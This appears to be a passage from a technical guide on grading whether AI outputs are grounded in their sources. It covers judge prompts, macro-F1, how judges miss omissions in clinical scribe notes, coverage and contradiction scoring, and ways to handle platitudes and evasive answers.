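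The two plain JSON templates have the same four labels. The stricter one requires a quotation that fully entails the sentence, instructs the judge to choose "unsupported" unless the evidence is indisputable, and allows only trivial outside knowledge. All three judges had fewer false passes and more false alarms with it than with the looser one. The templates also have different worked examples, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. The double-check reduced false passes and increased false alarms further, probably because the judge saw each sentence without the rest of the response or the document.

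No template was best for every judge. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the strict JSON template, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the implicit span-level template, which made GPT-4o far too lenient. A prompt that works well with one model needs to be retested before it is used with another.

A developer who chose a template by accuracy would pick the wrong one. Jacovi and colleagues say that 87 percent of the responses were good, so a judge that accepted everything would be right 87 percent of the time. (Their error rates fit 344 good responses and 62 bad ones, or 85 percent good.) The response-level template has the highest accuracy in the table, but it caught only four of the 62 bad responses and wrongly rejected four good ones, so GPT-4o would have been just as accurate if it had accepted everything.

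Macro-F1 corrects for this by giving good and bad responses equal weight. For each group, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the group that the judge finds. F1 combines the two:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
>
> macro-F1 = (F1 for good responses + F1 for bad responses) / 2

With the strict JSON template, GPT-4o rejected 101 responses, of which 42 were bad. There were 62 bad responses in total, so its precision on them was 42 percent (42/101) and its recall was 68 percent (42/62), which gives an F1 of 52. Its F1 on good responses was 88, so the average of the two is 70. The SimpleQA template averaged 47, barely better than accepting every response, which would give an F1 of 0 on bad responses and an average of about 46.

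Even macro-F1 isn't enough to choose a template, because it weights the two groups equally. A hospital might prefer the double-check template for its 18 percent false-pass rate and pay people to review the many false alarms. With only 62 bad responses, differences of a few points between templates mean little.

### Newer judges, similar trouble

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) updated the benchmark. It kept the requests and documents but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the prompt. On a new set of 320 labelled responses, the two judges had macro-F1 scores of 65.3 and 65.2.

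These scores are lower than the 70 or so that the best templates reached in the first version, but the newer judges are not worse. The three old judges scored only 53 to 60 on the new responses with the old prompt. Either the new set is harder or the first scores were inflated, since Jacovi and colleagues chose the best of seven templates on the same responses they used for the reported results.

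The small change in wording had a large effect on GPT-5. The published precision and recall imply that the share of bad responses it passed fell from 72 to 32 percent, while the share of good responses it rejected rose from 7 to 27 percent. Its macro-F1 improved from 61.8 to 65.2, but its accuracy fell from 79 to 72 percent. Accepting every response would have been 79 percent accurate. The new prompt is still better for finding bad responses.

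### Finding the error

A developer can learn from a verdict on the whole output that something is wrong, but not where. A failed claim narrows the search, though the error may be in any of several parts of the claim. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* gives the example "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations", from a summary of an article in which the police let Philips continue operating. Marking this claim as failed doesn't show whether the problem is the company, the police or the order.

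The researchers therefore had judges describe each error in a sentence. They built a benchmark of 1,405 news summaries with written descriptions of the errors, and used a model to match the judges' descriptions to those in the benchmark. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 67. The four judges averaged 60 when they could reason freely and 55 when they had to split the summary into facts first. Much of that gap came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dropped from 57 to 42, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did about equally well either way.

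Asking the judge to list errors, and counting a summary as inconsistent if it listed at least one, also gave a higher F1 than asking directly whether the summary was consistent. The direct question made judges less likely to flag a summary, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed many more errors.

The errors judges missed most often were true details that the source didn't contain. One article mentioned a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary added the asteroid's correct name, Ryugu. To test whether the judge's own knowledge was the problem, the researchers replaced such details with similar false ones, and GPT-4o then caught 88 percent of the errors it had previously missed. A prompt should therefore state that a claim's truth is not evidence that the source supports it. Even when told to check only facts in the summary, however, judges still often reported omissions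 as errors.

*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) locates errors by splitting the text further. Its method, QASemConsistency, turns each relation between an event and its details into a question and answer. In one example, an article reports that a man who had measles died and that the cause of death is still unknown, but a summary says he died of measles. The article supports "Who died? A man" but not "How did someone die? From measles", so the error must be in the cause.

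Under this method, 7 of the summary's 12 listed question-answer pairs passed, a score of 0.58. When the researchers split the same summary into ordinary claims, only 1 of 5 passed, a score of 0.2, because most of the claims mixed something true with something unsupported. Across their dataset, 27 percent of the events had both supported and unsupported details.

Annotators also agree more easily on small questions. Their agreement, where 0 is again chance, was between 0.67 and 0.78, compared with 0.35 in an earlier project where annotators highlighted words. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on the questions was between 76 and 82 percent. The question format itself seems to help, since another model's accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points when the researchers rewrote the pairs as plain statements. This much detail helps with diagnosing or repairing errors, but it is more than most graders need for a score.

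### Instructions for the clinic summary

The following template puts these lessons together. Nobody has tested this exact wording, so a developer should try it on some hand-labelled outputs first.

> You will receive a SOURCE and an OUTPUT written from it. Check only what the OUTPUT contains, and ignore anything it leaves out. First, list the claims in the OUTPUT, one checkable fact in each. Replace pronouns with nouns, and keep every name, number, date, condition and word of cause or doubt. Do not correct errors. Second, for each claim, copy the words of the SOURCE that come closest to supporting or contradicting it, or write "none". Third, reread each claim in context and give it one label. Use SUPPORTED if the SOURCE states or entails the claim. The claim may be less specific than the SOURCE, and it may name who did something if the SOURCE leaves only one reasonable reading. Use CONTRADICTED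 if the claim conflicts with the SOURCE. A different name, number or date for the same thing is a conflict, even if a loose reading could make both true. Use UNMENTIONED if the SOURCE neither supports nor contradicts the claim, even if you know the claim is true. To this label, add INFERENCE if the claim gives a cause, motive or result that the SOURCE only makes likely. Add PLATITUDE if the claim would fit almost any source on the subject. Otherwise add ADDITION. Use NO CLAIM for a greeting, question or other sentence with nothing to check. Finally, list any place where the OUTPUT changes the order of events or implies a cause that the SOURCE does not.

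A judge that follows these instructions should return this for the clinic summary:

| Claim | Rule | Closest words in the source | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The refrigerator failed in March | Less specific is fine | "failed on the night of 3 March" | SUPPORTED |
| 2. Staff discarded all 120 doses | One reasonable reading | "All 120 doses were discarded" | SUPPORTED |
| 3. The replacement is due by 30 March | A different date is a conflict | "will replace the unit by 20 March" | CONTRADICTED |
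| 4. The heat had spoiled the doses | A result the source only makes likely | "Staff found it at 14°C" | UNMENTIONED, INFERENCE |
| 5. Safe vaccine storage is important | Fits almost any source | none | UNMENTIONED, PLATITUDE |

The rule for claim 3 is there because a very literal judge could otherwise pass the claim, even though a patient who read the summary would come away with the wrong date.

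The template doesn't specify which claims pass, so a developer who decides to accept claim 4 but not claim 5 can change the scoring without running the judge again.

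## Deciding when omissions count and finding them

The clinic summary's scores of 0.4 and 0.8 don't reflect its two omissions, the temperature and the advice to go to the county hospital, because both formulas count only claims in the output.

Leaving out claims can even raise the scores. If the model deleted claims 3, 4 and 5, the summary would score 1.0 under both standards, because the source supports the two claims that remain. Adding the hospital advice would raise the support score from 0.4 to 0.5, but so would adding the temperature. A developer who wants complete outputs therefore needs a second measurement that starts from the source.

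### Three kinds of omission

Some omissions are harmless. A summary has to drop something, and a patient loses nothing by not knowing that the refrigerator had reached 14°C.

The county hospital matters more, because a patient who needs a vaccine has to know where to go. Leaving it out makes the summary worse but no less consistent with the notice, since the omission doesn't make any of the summary's claims false. It does lower the summary's coverage, which is the share of the source's important facts that the output contains.

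An omission becomes an inconsistency when it changes the meaning of a claim that remains. In the notice, the hospital advice applies only until the new refrigerator arrives, so a summary that drops "until then" makes the advice permanent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a medical consultation, in which "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in the written note. In that study, a model compared 53 clinicians' notes with the transcripts, and 107 of the 1,030 discrepancies it found were lost expressions of doubt like this one.

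An omission is an inconsistency in the strict sense only if the source doesn't support the sentence that is left. "The refrigerator failed in March" omits the day but still follows from the notice. "The drug works in adults" doesn't follow from "The drug works in adults under 60". A judge can catch this second kind of omission while checking claims. Requiring the source to support each claim is safer here than only checking for contradictions, which may let the claim through. For example, if a doctor says she thinks the patient has a contusion, a note that the patient has one doesn't contradict her, but her statement doesn't support it.

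### Why judges overlook what is missing

Models often fail to notice missing text, even when they can compare two texts line by line, so asking the judge whether anything important is missing is an unreliable way to find the other omissions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both versions and asked for the missing lines. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 of 71, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes, although a simple program could do the whole task.

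Added lines were much easier to detect than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86 on the code changes. Scores on deletions were 56.9 percent lower on average.

The proposed cause is attention, the mechanism through which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no text to attend to. When a marker reading "missing line" was put in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67 to 83, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40 to 62. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look. A judge can't use the marker in practice, because whoever inserts it must already know what is missing.

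These models date from early 2025, but newer ones have a similar problem with images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 452 images from which someone had removed an essential part of an object. The models correctly answered 40 to 70 percent of the time that the part was not visible, compared with 97.6 percent for human annotators. On the original images, every model was right at least 94 percent of the time.

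Omissions are also hard to find, for people as well as models, because a reviewer can question each entry in a list but has to think of a missing entry before asking about it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested this by adding two wrong words to lists of synonyms or removing two right ones. Two smaller models caught 71 and 86 percent of the wrong words but only 10 and 15 percent of the missing ones. A larger model found 38 percent of the missing words, but it also suggested more than five additions to each list that was already complete. Some of those suggestions may have been real synonyms, because the dictionary behind the lists has gaps.

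### Eight judges and 500 clinical notes

Fox and colleagues ran the most detailed test of judges on omissions. They studied AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. Three earlier audits had found that omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors in such notes.

The study has a commercial interest behind it. The researchers did the work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they designed one of the two methods they recommend. They have released the 500 note pairs, the prompts and the judges' verdicts, so others can check the main results.

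To test whether a judge notices a missing fact, one needs a note from which that fact is certainly missing. Clinicians' own notes were not a reliable starting point. A model compared 98 of them with their transcripts and found at least one important discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. Fox and colleagues therefore built their own answer key in four steps:

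1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note. Three further model checks looked for unsupported, trivial or missing entries.
2. A model repaired the clinician's note to match the list. This became the clean note, although 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check.
3. A model found every place where the clean note stated the chosen fact, and the researchers deleted some or all of them. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place.
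4. Two models from different families checked that the intended text had gone, that no other fact had gone with it and that the note still read naturally. A third check settled disagreements.

The first step worked well on consultations the researchers wrote, where the model found 646 of the 650 facts on the human-written lists. Deleting a fact completely was harder. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the checks, and the researchers discarded the rest, often because some trace of the fact remained.

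The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs the error is an omission, and in 202 it is an added or altered statement. By design, some copies with omissions still contain a fragment or full restatement of the omitted fact elsewhere in the note. All 202 added or altered statements and some omissions came from an earlier version of the benchmark. But using only the newly built omissions made the difference between the two kinds of error slightly larger.

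The researchers tested eight judge designs on 495 of the pairs. The designs combined three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether to answer yes or no or give a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. The main measure, paired discrimination, is how often the judge scores the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half and guessing giving 0.5.

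| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Discrimination, added or altered | Discrimination, omissions | Omissions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
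| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The low omission scores are unsurprising for the first four designs, which weren't asked to check for completeness, but more worrying for the last four.

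The last two columns give the results when a judge grades a single note, as it would in practice. The two yes/no judges that checked completeness caught over 40 percent of the omissions, but they also flagged almost a third of the clean notes, so the difference was mostly that they flagged notes more readily, whether or not anything was missing.

All eight designs used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off. Two of them, repeated with a Gemini model, scored at least 0.95 on added or altered content, but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of these two caught about 20 percent of the omissions on single notes, with a false-alarm rate of about 2 percent. A better model therefore helps, but omissions are still harder to detect than added or altered content.

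*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in judges of medical chatbot answers. Across three models and several prompts, the judges scored a complete answer above an incomplete one 49 to 66 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. To find 90 percent of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90 percent of all answers.

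### What failed and what helped

Fox and colleagues got the small gains in the table from ordinary changes to what the judge checked, the form of its answer and the number of times they asked it. They also edited the prompt for Composo's own judge, which contained a line stating that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of omissions caught from 16 to 26 percent without adding false alarms, but the judge was already flagging 12 percent of clean notes.

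An automatic prompt optimizer did no better. In one trial, its best prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on paired discrimination for the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new notes. In another, the gain on new notes was only 0.4 points.

What helped was replacing the open question with many specific ones. Instead of asking whether anything is missing, the judge lists the facts in the source and looks for each one in the output. Two methods do this:

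| | Separate steps | One long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | One call lists the facts, another removes weak ones and grades the rest by importance, and a third looks for each fact in the note | One call lists the facts, looks for each one and gives a score from 0 to 10 |
| When it flags a note | A critical fact is absent | The score is below 10 in most of three runs |
| Omissions caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
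| Critical omissions caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact and its importance | A number |

The optimizer had written the single prompt in an earlier search, but the prompt was useless until the researchers let the model write out its reasoning. They had at first allowed only a short answer, and listing and checking dozens of facts takes many more words.

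Both methods miss most omissions. The single prompt catches more than the separate steps and costs a tenth as much. The separate steps are more useful when a person has to correct the note, since "check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" is easier to act on than a score of 9. On real scribe notes, both methods raised many more false alarms, so their thresholds need to be reset for each new dataset.

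The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On notes held out from the optimizer, an ordinary judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. With extra reasoning, the ordinary judge reached 0.67 without the list and 0.70 with it.

The method with separate steps and the process the researchers used to build the benchmark both use a model to list the facts in the transcript. The method may therefore do well because it looks for the kind of fact that the researchers removed. They respond that a cruder method with entirely different prompts scored just as well, at 0.80. But that method also lists facts from the transcript, so this only partly answers the objection.

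Better evidence comes from real scribe notes with no planted errors. The method flagged 45 of the 87 notes in which a panel of models had verified omissions. In 34 of those 45, it named the missing fact the panel had found, although the researchers matched facts by their wording and call this result only indicative.

A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the method every time. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which system, but was one of the study's authors.

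A list of facts also needs to be based on a source. DeLucia and colleagues had a model write completeness criteria for medical questions without any source text, using two similar questions as examples. Judges using these criteria scored between 0.50 and 0.51, no better than guessing. For a summary or an answer from retrieved passages, the judge can at least read the source text that contains the facts it should look for.

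### Facts that survive elsewhere

Both methods fail when the output omits the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. In one test note, the examination section no longer records a critical finding, but the doctor's conclusions still refer to it. The method with separate steps caught none of the 57 omissions of this kind. The single prompt caught four, or 7 percent, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

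If a fact is deleted from one part of a document but still appears in another, whether that counts as an omission depends on the type of document. A short summary covers a fact by mentioning it anywhere, so a judge is right to pass it. But a colleague may read only the examination section of a clinical note and, if a finding is missing there, conclude that the doctor found nothing. In 55 of the 61 pairs in the full benchmark where a mention survived, it was under a different heading from the deleted one.

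Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section, so that a fact in the wrong section counts as missing from the section where it belongs. They haven't tested this. The method would suit notes and forms with fixed headings, but it makes little sense for a one-paragraph summary.

### Scoring coverage without hiding contradictions

Once there is a list of facts, the simplest score is the share that the output contains. The clinic notice has five facts, one in each sentence:

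| Fact in the notice | Verdict on the summary |
|---|---|
| The vaccine refrigerator failed | Met |
| Staff found it at 14°C | Missing |
| All 120 doses were discarded | Met |
| The manufacturer will replace it by 20 March | Contradicted |
| Until then, patients should go to the county hospital | Missing |

Simple coverage is 2/5 = 0.4. This score penalizes the wrong date and the missing temperature equally, but a wrong date is worse than a missing one because a patient may act on it.

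Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, treat the two differently. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about everyday photographs, each with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. A fact earns 1 point if the answer meets it, 0.5 if the answer partly meets it, 0 if it is missing and −2 if the answer contradicts it:

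> score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

A contradiction counts double in the denominator as well, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. For the clinic summary, the result is:

> (2 − 2 × 1) / (2 + 2 + 2 × 1) = 0/6 = 0

If the summary left the date out, it would have two facts met and three missing, for a score of 2/5 = 0.4. With the correct date, it would score 3/5 = 0.6. Stating a date therefore gains 0.2 if it is right and loses 0.4 if it is wrong, so the model should include one only if it is more than two-thirds sure. That seems reasonable for a clinic notice. A developer who wants more caution can increase the penalty.

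The score also depends on how specific each listed fact is. If the first entry were "The vaccine refrigerator failed on the night of 3 March", the summary's "in March" would only partly match it, and the score would fall to −0.5/6, or about −0.08.

In GAMUT's results, models left out facts far more often than they contradicted them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left out 29 percent of the listed facts and contradicted 4 percent. The weakest left out 68 percent and contradicted 8 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 left out more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (39 percent against 31) but contradicted less than half as many (2.6 percent against 5.9). Their overall scores were almost the same, at 53.1 and 51.8 percent.

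When a summary gets only one score, very different problems can produce the same number. The clinic summary scores 0, and so does a blank page, which misses all five facts and contradicts none. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses two scores, the share of facts covered and the share contradicted. The clinic summary gets 0.4 and 0.2, and the blank page gets 0 and 0.

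Most developers are better served by separate scores for coverage and contradictions, because low coverage calls for a longer or better-focused output and a contradiction calls for a correction. A developer can use a combined score to rank models, as long as the two separate scores appear beside it.

None of these scores penalizes unsupported additions. Claims 4 and 5 don't affect the clinic results because neither matches a fact on the list. In the study of clinical notes, a coverage score from the method with separate steps reached only 0.66 on added or altered content, while the best ordinary judges reached 0.94. A coverage score therefore has to be used together with the check on claims.

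The instructions in the previous section tell the judge to ignore anything the output leaves out. A second prompt can handle coverage, using a list that a person or another model call prepared from the source. Nobody has tested this exact wording either:

> You will receive a list of FACTS and an OUTPUT. Check each fact separately. Copy the words of the OUTPUT that come closest to stating the fact, or write "none". Then label the fact MET, PARTLY MET, MISSING or CONTRADICTED. Use PARTLY MET if the OUTPUT states the fact without a detail that the list includes. Use MISSING if a reader would have to guess the fact. Do not give an overall score.

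Whoever prepares the list should not see the output, because it is easy to overlook a fact that the output has also left out.

Average coverage is a poor way to detect a serious omission, because one missing allergy among 38 facts hardly changes it. In the clinical study, clean notes covered 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9 percent. In one test, flagging a note whenever a critical fact was absent caught 20.6 percent of the omissions, while a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Reporting "county hospital: missing" is also more useful to the clinic than reporting a coverage of 0.4.

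### Who decides which facts matter

To flag critical omissions, someone has to decide which facts are critical. The answer depends on the reader. Yu and colleagues have a model give each fact a weight of 3 if it is critical, 2 if it is moderately important and 1 if it is minor. These are plausible weights for two readers of the clinic summary:

| Fact | Verdict | Weight for a patient | Weight for the clinic's insurer |
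|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator failed | Met | 2 | 3 |
| Found at 14°C | Missing | 1 | 2 |
| 120 doses discarded | Met | 1 | 3 |
| Replacement by 20 March | Contradicted | 3 | 1 |
| Go to the county hospital | Missing | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted coverage | | 3/10 = 0.3 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Weighted contradiction | | 3/10 = 0.3 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

Coverage doubles when the intended reader changes, even though the summary and the verdicts stay the same, so a developer should specify the intended reader before anyone writes or weights the list.

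Models don't agree by default on which details are important. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the same details as critical, supporting or peripheral, and their agreement was only 0.177, where 0 is chance. After the researchers wrote a rubric, agreement between two graders rose to 0.662. They had also changed one of the models and used a larger set of details, so the rubric may not account for the whole increase.

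Under the rubric, a fact is critical if an error in it would lead the next clinician to do something different or would remove a safety net. It is supporting if the error would only make the record weaker, and peripheral otherwise. When in doubt, the grader chooses the lower grade. By this test, the hospital advice is critical for a patient and the temperature is peripheral.

A clinician with no other role in the study used the rubric to grade 12 findings from real scribe notes. Nine grades matched and three were one step away. In a second set of findings, graded by the physician author, 25 of 32 grades matched and the other seven were one step away. The samples are small but suggest that clinicians can apply the rubric fairly consistently.

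The grades that trigger an alarm are less certain. The physician author reviewed ten facts that the method had called critical and missing, and at first agreed that only one was critical. After seeing more context, the physician agreed on six. All ten mattered clinically, but the model had probably applied the label "critical" too broadly.

A judge and an expert can also agree that an answer is incomplete but identify different omissions. DeLucia and colleagues examined medical answers that both had called incomplete. By another model's assessment, the judge and the expert named the same main omission in 24.6 percent of cases and entirely different ones in 30.2 percent. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician noted that it lacked a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's comments were about missing advice on when to stop exercising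 and on conditions such as preeclampsia. A system that rewrote the answer from the judge's comments would not have addressed the clinician's concern.

Models also tend to list too many facts. The lists that Fox and colleagues extracted averaged 42 required facts per consultation, while lists written by people for similar consultations had 24. A cruder method that checked about 62 unfiltered facts flagged 98.7 percent of the clean notes, because no sensible note contains everything said in a consultation.

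For GAMUT, a model drafted the lists from web research and a small trained team revised them. General annotators couldn't improve on the model's drafts. The lists divide facts into three tiers, which count for 60, 30 and 10 percent of the score, so many background details can't outweigh a few essential facts. An answer can satisfy some entries with any two items from a longer list, which is useful when a good answer needs examples but not specific ones.

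When Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 acted as judges using these detailed lists, they ranked all 14 models in the same order, and their scores differed by no more than 1.8 points. A third judge gave scores 4 to 11 points higher but produced a similar ranking. This shows that different judges can apply a given list consistently, but not that the list contains the right facts.

A model can therefore draft the list of critical facts, but someone who knows the reader should approve it. This takes less than a minute for the clinic notice. When there are thousands of different sources, a person can write the rubric and check only a sample of the model's lists.

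## Handling platitudes and other statements too general to be wrong

Claim 5 in the clinic summary, "Safe vaccine storage is important", isn't an error, but a reader learns nothing about the clinic from it. It is one of several kinds of statement that a judge will rarely find wrong:

| Kind | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | I hope this summary helps. | No claim |
| Opinion | The clinic handled the problem well. | No claim |
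| General advice | Ask a doctor if you have questions about vaccines. | Unmentioned: a platitude |
| Truism | Safe vaccine storage is important. | Unmentioned: a platitude |
| Vague summary | The clinic had trouble with some equipment. | Supported |

The vague summary is the hardest to deal with. The notice entails it, so it meets both standards, even though it leaves out everything a patient would want to know.

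Some opinions and advice can also be checked against the source. "The clinic regrets the failure" attributes an opinion to the clinic, and a judge can check whether the notice contains it. "Patients should go to the city hospital" is advice, but it contradicts the notice, which directs patients to the county hospital. A judge that skipped all advice would miss this error, so it should skip advice only when the source has nothing on the subject.

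### Pass, fail or leave out

A grader can pass platitudes, fail them or leave them out of the count. Under the support standard, the choice changes the clinic summary's score:

| Treatment of platitudes | Clinic summary | With five more platitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3/5 = 0.6 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
| Fail | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Leave out | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Platitudes pass the contradiction standard by default because they almost never contradict the source, which also makes them safer padding than invented details. Adding five more to the clinic summary raises its score from 4/5 to 9/10, and adding fifteen instead raises it to 19/20, with no new information. If the grader leaves platitudes out of the count, the score stays at 3/4 however many the model adds.

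Failing platitudes makes sense when every sentence has to come from the source, as in a note for a patient's record. Elsewhere it is harsh, especially if one failed claim fails the whole output, because an otherwise perfect summary would then fail for saying that vaccine storage is important.

Leaving platitudes out of the score is the best default, but it has two gaps. If an output contains only platitudes, the score is 0/0, so the grader needs a separate rule that fails such outputs. Vague or repeated claims also still count when the source supports them, so they can raise the score. If the clinic summary stated five more times, in different words, that staff discarded the doses, its support score would rise from 2/4 (0.50) to 7/9 (about 0.78).

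### Rejecting answers that avoid the question

On its own, the consistency check in FACTS Grounding, the Google benchmark whose judge prompts appeared earlier, is easy to pass with a response that makes hardly any claims. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the problem with three replies that are consistent with their documents but useless:

| Request | Reply | Missing specifics |
|---|---|---|
| The main causes of the Great Depression | It was a difficult time "with many causes and effects" | Stock speculation, bank failures, trade policies |
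| The key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy | It is renewable and clean, "but it has some challenges too" | Cost, geographic limits, effects on wildlife |
| The main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter | The company "faced challenges in Q3" | Market trends, competition, operational setbacks |

The benchmark therefore has a filter for replies that don't address the request. Three judge models each receive the request, the reply and a second reply for comparison. They list the instructions in the request, rank them by importance and check whether the reply follows each one. Each judge then rates the reply as having no issues, minor issues or major issues. A reply is ineligible only if all three judges find major issues. An ineligible reply counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word.

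The filter is weak. On 450 labelled replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 37 percent of the ineligible ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26 percent and GPT-4o 19 percent. The three judges wrongly flagged between 5 and 16 percent of the eligible replies. These figures assume that "positive" in the published error rates means ineligible. Otherwise the judges would have rejected most of the eligible replies, which doesn't fit the filter's small effect on scores. Since all three judges have to agree, the filter can't catch more than GPT-4o alone, so it would miss at least four-fifths of the ineligible replies in this test. Jacovi and colleagues chose unanimity to remove only the worst replies and keep the benchmark focused on grounding.

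Showing the judges the document as well as the request made them miss even more vague replies. Gemini's catch rate fell from 26 to 8 percent. This is surprising because the document contains the specifics that those replies lack.

The filter lowered the nine tested models' average scores by between 0.4 and 2.9 points, a reduction Jacovi and colleagues describe as 1 to 5 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8 to 82.9 and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6 to 83.6. The gap between the two models was within the margin of error both before and after filtering. The filter misses many evasive replies, so the small drop doesn't show that they were rare.

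This kind of filter suits answers to specific questions. For summaries, where the request is often just "summarize this", the coverage check in the previous section is more useful because a vague summary will miss most of the facts on the list.

### Requiring support only for what matters

Another approach is to require support only for statements that matter to the reader. In a 2024 study of commercial AI tools for legal research, legal experts graded answers to 202 questions by hand. An answer counted as grounded only if it cited an applicable source for every "material" legal proposition, meaning one that was relevant to the question and not trivial, so a statement such as "courts interpret laws" would need no citation.

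The experts were stricter about falsehoods and marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement, material or not. In effect, they applied the support standard to material statements and required the rest only to be true. This combination also works well for a consistency judge, with the source in place of the law. A trivial statement needs no support, but it still fails if the source contradicts it.

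The same rubric has a category for answers that are true but don't help. For example, a tool asked whether California police must tell drivers why they stopped them might reply that officers need a warrant to enter a house. The graders would count this as a refusal, so irrelevant truths could not improve a tool's accuracy.

What counts as material depends on the reader, as the weights for coverage did. "Vaccines can spoil if they get too warm" is background for a patient who wants to know where to go. For the clinic's insurer, it may be the reason to pay for 120 doses, so it should have support. An additional grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the first three graders' final label on 85.4 percent of a sample of 48 answers. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well graders agree on materiality alone.

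### Counting only claims that can be checked

A grader can also exclude empty statements earlier, when it lists the claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as descriptions of a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. It checks claims against web search results instead of a source, but the extraction step would work the same way for a consistency judge.

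They compared their extraction with that of SAFE, an earlier method designed to extract everything. SAFE's lists included "3.2 is a number" and "*All My Sons* has key themes". Three raters each compared the two methods' lists for 120 texts and chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. The raters preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgments, and 19 of those were marginal preferences.

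The comparison favors VeriScore in two ways. The raters applied the criterion that Song and colleagues had designed VeriScore to meet. Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its last step, which removes irrelevant claims, to save money. That step might have removed some trivial entries, although they found that it also removes verifiable claims.

VeriScore's claim counts for different kinds of writing are better evidence. It extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of nonfiction books, 2.08 from biographies and only 0.03 from stories, which is roughly what we would expect from a method that ignores content with nothing to check.

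Some claims were still too general to check, such as one that a journal had published a systematic review on sex differences and nicotine in 2019, with no indication of which review. Deciding what counts as one event or state is also difficult, and Song and colleagues call their definition a working one.

VeriScore also penalizes answers that say very little. The score is an F1, as defined earlier, but here precision is the share of claims that pass, and recall depends on how many pass:

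> precision = supported claims / all verifiable claims
>
> recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

K is the number of claims expected of a full answer, which Song and colleagues set to the median for each kind of task. Suppose K is 5 for the clinic notice. Without the platitude, the summary has four claims, two of them supported. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its score is about 0.44. A summary containing only claim 1 would have perfect precision, but its recall would be 0.2 and its score about 0.33.

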